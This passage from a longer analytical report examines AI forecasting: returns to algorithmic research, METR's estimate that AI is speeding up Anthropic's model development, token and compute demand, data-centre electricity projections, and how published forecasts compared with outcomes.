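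The results are very sensitive to r near the threshold. Suppose efficiency is growing 3-fold a year when AI takes over the research, and β is again 1. Over the next four years, efficiency rises 14-fold if r is 0.64, 81-fold if r is 1, and about 38,000-fold if r is 1.2. In the last case, the equation gives infinite efficiency about seven months later, so something it leaves out, such as a limit on how efficient algorithms can be, would have to slow the growth before then.

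The OpenAI figures give r = 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64, which is below the threshold of 1. They come from a few years at one company whose researchers were human. AI could raise r if better methods made each AI researcher more capable as well as needing less compute to run, or lower it if extra ideas are of little use without the compute to test them. AI researchers also run on chips, so when the stock of chips is fixed, they compete for compute with the experiments they design. Nobody has measured r well enough to tell whether it is above or below 1, but even at 0.64, efficiency would keep improving if compute stopped growing completely.

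### Models that join the links together

Takeoff models combine these relationships with investment and automation. Tom Davidson published one in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI published GATE, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, in 2025. In both, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms. Chips and algorithms determine effective compute, which determines the share of tasks AI can automate. Automation raises economic output, which funds more investment. Davidson's model also lets AI automate part of the research itself.

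A linked model keeps a scenario consistent because the analyst chooses quantities such as the returns to research, and the equations produce the growth rates of compute, efficiency and automation together. A power shortage, for instance, would reduce the number of chips in use and hence the number of experiments. Efficiency would then improve more slowly, AI would automate fewer tasks, and companies would have less reason to invest. Running the model with many inputs gives a joint range for all the factors, including correlations that an expert judging the factors in pairs could easily miss.

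The disagreement is then about the model's inputs. The model will produce futures in which compute stalls and efficiency accelerates if it assumes high returns to research, but not if it assumes low ones. Gundlach and colleagues object that GATE and *AI 2027* both assume steady efficiency gains regardless of the level of compute. If most gains depend on scale, such models understate how much a shortage of compute would slow AI progress. A linked model can therefore show what follows from an assumption about how efficiency depends on compute, but agreement among models that share the assumption is not evidence that it is correct.

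### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that AI can change how fast software improves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

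The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz adds that the result depends partly on unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once in 2026, with no lasting change in pace.

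*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If METR is right, progress can speed up a great deal without a matching change in the growth of training compute.

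Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help for overall progress to become twice as fast. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Training compute contributes part of overall progress, so if its growth hasn't changed, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Research also needs experiments, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the gain, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, Cotra puts the speed-up now needed at about 10-fold, compared with the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

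A tenfold gain in labour is about what it would take to offset the slowdown in the example. After four years of growing 2-fold instead of 4-fold, experimental compute would be 16 times lower than it would otherwise have been. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. To keep research going at the same pace, labour would have to rise by:

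16^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) = 9.7 times

Cotra estimates that AI has already provided roughly this much at one company. But the formula assumes that more thinking can replace experiments over a 16-fold range, far beyond any evidence. If researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, no increase in labour would be enough.

Tadepalli also disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If both rose by the same factor, AI would account for 55% of their joint effect, which would reduce its share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. METR's conclusion about training compute does not address this objection, because experiments are a separate use of compute.

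The distinction matters a lot if chips are scarce. Under Greenblatt's model, tripling both labour and experimental compute would make research three times as fast, while tripling labour alone would make it 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. AI would still help considerably, but much less than the record from a growing company suggests. Tadepalli's split could give AI too little credit if Anthropic couldn't get the extra chips at a reasonable price, and it isn't clear from public evidence how much its research compute grew.

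Anthropic's total compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, so the assessment does not show what AI would do at a company whose compute had stopped growing. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis of specific bottlenecks would be the most useful evidence here, but Anthropic redacted it, according to Mowshowitz.

### Why a shared trend can't settle it

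Suppose efficiency depends partly on the passage of time, as people think of new ideas, and partly on compute:

log of efficiency = constant + b × years + c × log of compute

If compute grows exactly 4-fold a year, its natural logarithm rises by 1.39 every year, so the last two terms rise by b + 1.39c. Efficiency growth of 3-fold a year fixes that sum at 1.10, but does not fix b and c separately. Complete independence gives b = 1.10 and c = 0, full proportionality gives b = 0 and c = 0.79, and an even mixture gives b = 0.55 and c = 0.40. All three fit the past perfectly but predict different efficiency growth once compute growth changes. More years of the same growth would not help distinguish them, because all three would fit those years equally well.

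Compute growth varies in practice, but other things change at the same time. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities around the time that developers began to use reasoning tokens, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. These changes came within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed. An index based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration, possibly because developers hadn't trained their models for that setting.

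Progress at Anthropic accelerated without a matching acceleration in the growth of training compute. This counts against any rule that ties efficiency to the size of training runs alone. It doesn't refute the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which uses the total compute for training and experiments, unless growth in that total also failed to speed up.

A real slowdown in compute growth would be a better test, though it would take time. Under the two views in the example, efficiency would differ by a factor of 1.7 after one year, 3 after two years and 9 after four. Estimates of a single model's training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the first year would reveal little. The cause of the slowdown also matters. If investors lost interest, companies would hire fewer researchers and buy fewer chips, and nobody could separate the two effects. A shortage of power or chips would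 avoid this problem by leaving the researchers in place. For the test to work, the shortage would also have to affect all the leading developers, because one company with too few chips can copy methods that others discovered with more.

Experiments could provide an answer sooner. Checking the LSTM result at larger scale would take little compute. A run of 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute of the largest so far, would take one H100 about three days at 40% of its peak speed, although LSTMs rarely use chips that well. To test how much the discovery of new methods depends on compute, a developer could give similar teams of AI agents the same amount of time but different amounts of compute for experiments, then compare how much compute their methods save in training runs of one fixed size. If ten times the experimental compute produced barely more progress, compute would not be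 the main constraint. Such a trial would last weeks, so it could not show how quickly ideas become harder to find over several years.

Until someone has such results, a scenario set should include slow compute growth with fast efficiency growth but mark it as unlikely. Excluding this combination was easier to defend when people did nearly all the research. It could now plausibly happen if AI does most of the research and finds methods that work without larger experiments. The set should state that condition, because there is much less support for fast efficiency growth when compute stalls and AI contributes little to research.

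## Whether deployment follows compute and efficiency

More chips and better algorithms let companies run more AI, but deployment also depends on how much people use it. One view is that use keeps up because, as AI becomes more capable and cheaper, people find more uses for it, and companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. The opposing view is that deployment lags because companies need years to reorganise their work, laws restrict some uses, many people distrust the results, and there may be too few chips to serve everyone.

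The British government's 2026 scenarios mostly reflect the first view. The Government Office for Science expects commercial and security pressures to drive rapid adoption in most futures. In the Open Frontier scenario, use runs ahead of technical progress. Use doesn't lag far behind technical progress in any of the scenarios, although the Office accepts that it could.

The set therefore has no case in which AI keeps improving but deployment is low. Anyone using it to bound job losses or electricity demand would need to add one.

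### Fast and slow adopters

AI use can spread quickly when individuals can decide for themselves. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Mathematicians need nobody's permission to try a new model, though some of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI.

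Organisations face obstacles to using AI that a better model doesn't remove. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports a survey of energy companies in which the largest barrier to using more AI was a lack of digital skills. Scattered data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity also held companies back. Even among software developers, who were early users, only about 47% used AI daily in mid-2025.

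Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that software development alone caused the shortage of AI computing power in early 2026. If so, total use can grow very fast while most organisations have barely changed how they work. The views that use keeps up and that it lags may then both be right, the first about demand for chips and the second about how widely AI has spread through the economy. Planners should therefore bound chip demand and AI's spread separately.

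### How cheaper tokens can increase total compute

The compute needed to serve users depends on how many tokens they want and how many operations each token takes. Suppose better methods cut the operations per token by a factor s each year, and prices fall equally. Let e be the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, and let g be the yearly growth in use that would have happened at constant prices, for instance because more people learn what AI can do. Then:

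growth in tokens = g × s^e

growth in compute needed = g × s^(e − 1)

The table assumes that g and s are both 3.

| Response to price (e) | Growth in tokens per year | Growth in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2× | 1.7× |
| 1 | 9× | 3× |
| 1.5 | 15.6× | 5.2× |

If e is above 1, cheaper tokens increase the total compute users need, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. The world's capacity to serve a fixed model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, which would be enough for the first two rows but not for the third.

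The token record doesn't determine e. Tokens have grown about tenfold a year. With s at 3, that growth is consistent with either a weak response to price (e = 0.5, g = 5.8) or a strong one (e = 1.5, g = 1.9). If efficiency stopped improving, tokens would still grow 5.8-fold a year in the first case and 1.9-fold in the second.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. But the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Tokens can become cheaper while compute becomes more expensive if each token needs much less compute.

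Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use AI for longer tasks. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives rough estimates of the chip electricity used by one open model with 70 billion parameters. A simple text reply uses about 0.05 watt-hours (Wh), while a task in which the model reasons and works through several steps as an agent uses about 50 Wh, or 1,000 times as much.

Take 100 text replies, which use 5 Wh in total. A year later, the model has become ten times as efficient, so a reply uses 0.005 Wh and an agentic task 5 Wh. If just one of the 100 requests is now an agentic task, the total is:

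99 × 0.005 + 1 × 5 = 5.5 Wh

Electricity use per user has risen by 10%, although every kind of request uses a tenth of the electricity it used to. If the number of users also triples, total use is 3.3 times what it was.

The number of users is a poor guide to electricity use. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, about four times what ChatGPT received in mid-2025, would use 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, assuming a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use. Most of the electricity must go to other work, such as training, video, agents and ordinary computing, but AI companies haven't published a breakdown.

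### Epoch AI's estimates of supply and demand

Epoch AI adjusted its estimate of how many tokens the newest Nvidia chips could supply using 111 tests of a model very similar to Kimi K2.6. In those tests, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The adjustment cut the estimate for short requests from 36 billion output tokens a second to 20 billion. The estimate assumes that these chips only serve users and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

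Demand is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI used several rough indicators. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. If each output token comes with eight input tokens, that is about 130 million output tokens a second. The research newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion tokens a second for all providers, or roughly 600 million output tokens a second at the same ratio.

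Another indicator is potential demand, extrapolated from the heaviest users. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the world's roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Most of them don't yet use AI that heavily.

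Whether there is enough capacity depends on how long requests are. The table shows how long supply would stay ahead of demand from the end of 2025 if supply grew 3.4-fold a year and demand grew tenfold.

| Input tokens per request | Supply (output tokens per second) | Time until a demand of 200 million overtakes it | Time until a demand of 4 billion overtakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
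| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already overtaken |

The date of a shortage is therefore very uncertain, ranging from before the end of 2025 to 2030. It is much clearer that demand is growing faster than supply, even with capacity for agentic work growing 4.6-fold a year.

Signs of a compute shortage appeared in the first half of 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant reached 4 million a week. Either company may also have had commercial reasons, but both were rationing compute by favouring some uses over others.

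Tokens could still grow tenfold a year if the average number of operations per token fell by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4 = 2.9 a year. That seems achievable, since it is close to the 3.2-fold yearly gain that Tadepalli derived from the prices of open models. But users would then be using nearly all of the efficiency gain for more tokens, leaving little for better answers. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, while the largest ones become more expensive and are used mainly for work such as coding, where customers will pay more.

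### Who uses the world's AI compute

The total number of AI chips is also a poor measure of how much people use chatbots and agents, because most of the chips belong to or serve organizations other than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Epoch AI estimated each of these three companies' compute separately and put their combined share at 20% to 30% at the end of 2025.

OpenAI published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Dividing this capacity by the power that each generation of chips needs gives an estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 leads to a similar figure. Anthropic had at least 1 million, judging by one large Amazon site and an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, mostly in two data centres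 in Memphis.

These add up to about 3.4 million, but the three companies' share also depends on how many of the world's chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, 16 million were running and the companies used 21% of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was 28%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) warns that the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain.

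Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but perhaps only half of that went to their leading AI models. The rest ran Google's cloud business and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Together, the five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

Deployment of language models can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by displacing other uses. If OpenAI's even split between research and serving users also held at Anthropic and xAI, the three companies used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute to serve users. Taking over all the remaining compute would increase that capacity 7- to 10-fold. If the ratio of demand to supply grew 2.9-fold a year, demand would exhaust even that increase in about two years, and in practice the other users would not give up all their chips.

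### Data-centre electricity

Electricity use is the best-documented case because its record is longer and earlier forecasts of it have already failed. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the computing output of the world's data centres rose about 6.5-fold from 2010 to 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. A forecast that got the growth in computing right but held efficiency fixed would have overestimated electricity use in 2018 by a factor of about six.

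Such a forecast combines two trends that could not have occurred together, since computing would not have grown so fast if each unit had kept using as much electricity. Computing output grew 26% a year and efficiency 25%, so their effects on electricity use almost cancelled out. Had efficiency improved by only 15% a year with the same growth in output, electricity use would have doubled.

Part of that gain came from a one-time move of work from companies' own server rooms into large data centres, which use far less electricity for cooling and other overheads. The IEA puts total electricity use at 1.89 times that of the computing equipment in companies' own data centres, and 1.13 times in the largest ones. This ratio can't fall below 1, so the largest data centres could save at most another 12% by cutting overheads. Further savings have to come from chips and software.

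Data centres' electricity use is no longer flat. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, it grew 12% a year in the five years to 2024. In 2025 it rose 17% to 485 TWh, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. These increases came despite the 33-fold fall in energy per text prompt that Google reported for the year to May 2025.

The AI figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If both figures were correct and covered the same chips, operations per unit of electricity would have doubled in a year, but the IEA finds that leading chips improve by 30% to 40%. At OpenAI, electrical power tripled while computing power grew fourfold, which fits the IEA's range. The two organisations probably count different equipment, so an analyst shouldn't combine compute growth from one with electricity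 growth from the other.

### The IEA's four cases

The IEA starts its projections from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship. It calculates each server's power as:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

It then adds the electricity for cooling and other overheads. A server that draws 30% of its maximum power when idle draws 47.5% at 25% utilisation and 65% at 50% utilisation. Doubling its work therefore raises its electricity use by only 37%, so use of existing servers can grow considerably before it shows up in the electricity record.

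The four cases vary demand, bottlenecks and efficiency.

| Case | What it assumes | 2030 (TWh) | Yearly growth from 2025 | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Central projection | 945 | 14% | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption; shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections ease | 1,008 | 16% | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as the Base Case; smaller and more efficient models | 868 | 12% | 1,013 |
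| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | 833 | 11% | 942 |

The highest case for 2030 is only 21% above the lowest. Even in the Lift-Off case, data centres' electricity use grows more slowly than it did in 2025, when it rose 17%. If that rate continued, data centres would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030, more than in any of the cases. The IEA expects slower growth because memory chips and grid connections are scarce, but a set of bounds should still include a case in which the latest rate continues.

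The range is also narrow because no case combines fast adoption with slow efficiency gains, or slow adoption with fast gains. High Efficiency uses 8% less electricity than the Base Case in 2030. Applying the same saving to Headwinds gives 765 TWh, and raising Lift-Off by the equivalent amount gives about 1,100 TWh. Repeating the calculation for 2035 widens the range from 942–1,637 TWh to about 800–1,930 TWh.

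Growth since 2019 has averaged almost 13% a year, which leads to about 880 TWh in 2030 if that rate continues. With six yearly changes and an assumed noise of 0.03, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% band of 700 to 1,120 TWh. The published cases all fall inside this band but cover only about two fifths of it.

The IEA's lower bound for 2035, the Headwinds case, has risen since 2025 from about 700 TWh to 942 TWh, although the IEA calls it largely unchanged. One passage of the 2026 report still gives the old range of 700 to 1,700 TWh.

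*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that the electricity consumption of six large technology companies will grow from 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030, or 13% to 17% a year. Its three scenarios differ only in how fast the companies add sites. Like the IEA's model, the paper's model derives electricity consumption from the equipment that companies install, so neither can test whether customers' use follows compute. If companies installed chips that customers didn't use, neither model would show the shortfall unless the analysts lowered the assumed utilisation.

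### Which combinations the records exclude

The IEA notes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often people use AI or how much they rely on it. Existing measures cover different periods and exclude different things.

| Measure | Usable record | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity | 2010 to 2018, and yearly since about 2019 | Fast growth in tokens with constant energy per token |
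| Revenue of AI companies | About 3 years | Very little, because growth has varied too much |
| Compute used by leading developers | Three year-end values for OpenAI | Growth that would take their share past 100% |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | About 18 months | The same growth continuing beyond 2028 |
| Tokens | About 1 year | Tenfold yearly growth for long at a fixed model size and request length |
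| Adoption by organisations | Separate surveys | Nothing yet |

Electricity supply sets the firmest limit on how fast deployment can grow. AI-focused data centres used roughly 150 TWh in 2025. If the number of tokens grew tenfold a year and the energy per token stayed the same, these data centres would need about half of the world's present electricity after two years and several times the world's present total after three. Even if only half of their electricity went to serving users, the third year's demand would be impossible to meet.

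ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate they would exceed the world's population during 2028. Once the number of users reaches that limit, use can grow only if each person uses more AI or if agents work unsupervised, and user counts would not measure either.

Two of the exclusions in the 27-combination example need new reasons. Slow efficiency with fast deployment was excluded on the grounds that services spread slowly unless they get cheaper. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while chip rental became more expensive. Customers will evidently pay for more capable models even when compute is scarce. The exclusion still holds in the example, but only because capacity would run out. Even with fast compute growth, slow efficiency limits token growth to 4 × 1.5 = 6-fold a year, half of what fast deployment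 needs.

Fast compute growth with slow deployment is plausible for a year or two but hard to sustain for four, so whether to exclude this combination should depend on the length of the scenario. For a time, developers can use new chips for research without many new customers. But the IEA expects capital spending to absorb almost all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash in 2026, which leaves them dependent on lenders and investors if sales disappoint.

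None of the records rules out AI becoming very capable while organisations adopt it slowly. Fast growth in token use is not evidence against this, because a few million programmers and their agents could account for most of that growth.

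## How published ranges compared with what happened

Most published ranges are for 2030 or later, so few could have been proved wrong yet. AI capabilities and chip stocks rarely shrink, so an upper limit can be proved wrong early, while most lower limits can't be tested until their date arrives. A check in December 2026 is therefore more likely to find ranges that were too low than ranges that were too high.

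| Forecast | What it gave | Later value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios, 2023: AI capability in 2030 | From "call and response" to early general AI | Highly autonomous systems by June 2026 | Inside, but the lower end has failed |
| OECD trajectories, evidence to October 2025: software time horizon in mid-2030 | 4 hours to over a month | About 12 hours in February 2026 | Inside, but the lower end has probably failed |
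| Cotra, January 2026: time horizon at the end of 2026 | 15 to 40 hours | About 12 hours by February | Probably too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: pace of progress | The scenario's own dates | 70% to 90% as fast by August 2026 | Too fast |
| Dean, April 2025: leading developer's chips in late 2025 | 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI | Held |
| Dean, April 2025: largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest known run | Probably too high |
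| Estimate cited in the UK's 2023 report: high-quality text runs out | As early as 2026 | Before 2030, as of June 2026 | Early end was too early |

### Lower limits that AI passed early

The UK Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios had a lower extreme for capability in which AI would improve gradually and only respond to requests, under human oversight. The office noted then that autonomous agents could do only fairly basic tasks, and asked whether truly autonomous ones would exist by 2030. Its June 2026 update found that AI systems already had a high degree of autonomy. The lowest capability score in the update describes systems that write nearly all code and finish jobs that would take an experienced person days, so the old lower extreme became obsolete in less than three years. The range as a whole has not failed, because its upper extreme was AI that improves itself, sets its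 own goals and acts in the physical world without human input.

The OECD's trajectories can be checked more exactly. Hobbs and colleagues started from a time horizon of 137 minutes on software tasks, doubling every seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops at about 4 hours. By mid-2030, it reaches 2 days if each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, 24 days if the doubling time stays constant, and more than a month if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They consider the measure unreliable beyond a month.

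Claude Opus 4.5 passed the OECD's stalled value in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. But that figure comes from METR's revised tasks, and the revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to about 212 minutes. Starting from 212 minutes, the OECD's stalled trajectory would level off at about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 also exceeded this level, with a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, although its 95% interval extends down to 5.3 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the 12-hour figure doesn't already include this correction, a 20% cut would lower it to about 9.6 hours, which is still above 7 hours.

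The horizon also grew faster than in any of the OECD's trajectories. All of them except the stalled one begin with a doubling in about seven months, but the horizon grew 3.4-fold in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The OECD's "slow" trajectory reaches 2 days in mid-2030. The OECD counts a day as 24 hours of work, so this means 48 hours, or six ordinary working days. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have passed 48 hours in October 2026 on METR's trend since 2023, and would pass it in March 2027 on the trend since 2019. Both dates are more than three years before mid-2030.

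Cotra's forecast is a better test because it came with percentiles and a date less than a year away. On January 14, 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. Of the 19 METR tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

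Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February, the trend since 2019 gives 38 hours by the end of December, just inside Cotra's range, and the trend since 2023 gives 68 hours, which is above it. But if the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the same trends give 17 and 30 hours, both inside the range. The forecast was probably too low, but this may be impossible to confirm, because nearly all of Cotra's range lay above 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR added longer tasks in November, but their results may not be comparable with the scale Cotra had in mind.

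### Forecasts that were too high, and some that held

Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compares *AI 2027* with events and finds that AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the choice of measures and how they are averaged. The largest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, although the forecasters suspect that they chose a poor survey question to measure this. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario predicted, and leading American developers had weaker security than it described.

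Some parts of *AI 2027* held up better. It placed the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and a capability index showed a gap of about four months. The forecasters still find its 12% figure for China's share of the world's AI compute reasonable, but they say they have little idea of the current share, so their view barely tests the figure.

They dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those about compute in late 2025, but the compute predictions can be checked against Epoch AI's later estimates. Dean's figures give the leading company 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million. The match is impressive, but Dean was forecasting less than a year ahead, when the factories that would make most of those chips already existed.

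Dean was less successful at forecasting how developers would use the chips. The scenario's largest training run by February 2026 uses eight times the compute of Grok 4, although a run larger than Grok 4's may have gone unreported.

Two forecasts cited in the UK's 2023 report were for 2026. The first was that high-quality training text might run out as early as that year. The 2026 update forecasts that this will happen before 2030, but that images, video and AI-written text may let developers keep scaling anyway. The second was that spending on AI would exceed $300 billion in 2026. This forecast was easier to meet because it had no upper limit, and it very probably held, although the available figures measure something slightly different. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection of $736 billion in capital spending by five American companies over 2025 and 2026.

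### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had reversed part of the change. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved earlier to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also cut their estimates of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for the milestone from three years of work to one.

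The August update moved the dates slightly earlier. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10 moved them much earlier, although it covered a more demanding milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. All its authors thought this would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Before that update, even the author with the earliest dates had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

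AI has not reached either milestone, so none of these dates has proved right or wrong. If it reaches them in 2027, the original scenario will have been closer than the correction of December 2025. The last three revisions all brought the dates forward, but this is only weak evidence that the forecasters were adjusting too slowly. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

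### Wrong rates, broken trends and excluded combinations

Cotra's forecast seems to have missed because it used the wrong growth rate, not because the trend broke afterwards. The data available at the time could have supported a better forecast, because models released from 2024 onward already suggested that horizons were doubling every 109 days. Extending that rate from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours gives 64 hours by the end of 2026, while the trend since 2019 gives about 20.

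This miss counts against relying on the longest record, but not against extrapolation in general. The OECD also relied on the longest record, a reasonable choice because longer records had produced better forecasts in the tests on 53 technologies. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to 131 days, just inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days.

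*AI 2027* used rates that were too high, which counts against its linked model, because overestimating how much AI speeds up research brings forward every date that depends on it. The lower extreme in the UK's 2023 scenarios also failed, which counts against morphological analysis, specifically the choice of outcomes for each factor. Judging which pairs of outcomes were compatible could not have corrected this, because the experts had already decided what "low capability" meant. The predicted date for running out of text was too early, which counts against relying on resource ceilings, since these often move when developers find substitutes.

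The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is the best candidate for a break in trend. If METR's estimate is right, it counts against every method that assumes a constant rate, including the usual error bands. Forecasters can also predict a break but get its direction wrong. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. The forecast period has another year left, but Anthropic's progress has so far sped up instead.

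The clearest case of a wrongly excluded combination comes from the Centre for Future Generations, whose code removed the situation that existed when it published its scenarios. The error was in its judgements about which pairs of outcomes could occur together. A single detailed story like *AI 2027* leaves out far more combinations. It links rapid progress in coding with the Chinese government taking control of the country's AI industry, and so far only the coding progress has happened.

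The British update may have created a similar gap. The 2023 set had a scenario with highly capable open models, but the Government Office for Science merged it into Take-Off, in which few people have access to the best systems. None of the new scenarios combines a capability score of 3 or more with an access score above 3, so none would fit a future in which open models keep up with the best closed ones.

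### Too few cases to establish calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% ranges. One outcome is very little evidence of calibration. Cotra's range ran from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss such a range 40% of the time. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. That had not happened by early December, as one would expect nine times out of ten.

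Suppose a forecaster publishes ten independent 80% ranges and eight of them contain the outcome. The observed hit rate matches the stated 80%, but the 95% interval for the forecaster's true hit rate runs from 44% to 97%. With 80 hits in 100 cases, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. Only one of the seven forecasts in the table above came with stated percentiles.

The forecasts also overlap. If hits and misses have an average correlation of ρ, then n forecasts are worth fewer independent ones:

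effective number of forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between them, ten forecasts carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of forecasts would carry more than two. Cotra, the OECD and the AI Futures Project all relied on METR's time horizons, and the Government Office for Science used them as one source among many. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 made several forecasts look too low at once, but this was a single surprise. If that figure were wrong, several of the verdicts would change together.

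The same problem affects the August update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead. They estimated when AI would automate coding from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave basically the same answer "independently" and became somewhat more confident. In its simplest version, the method based on programmers' speed is:

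months to go = doubling time × log2((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

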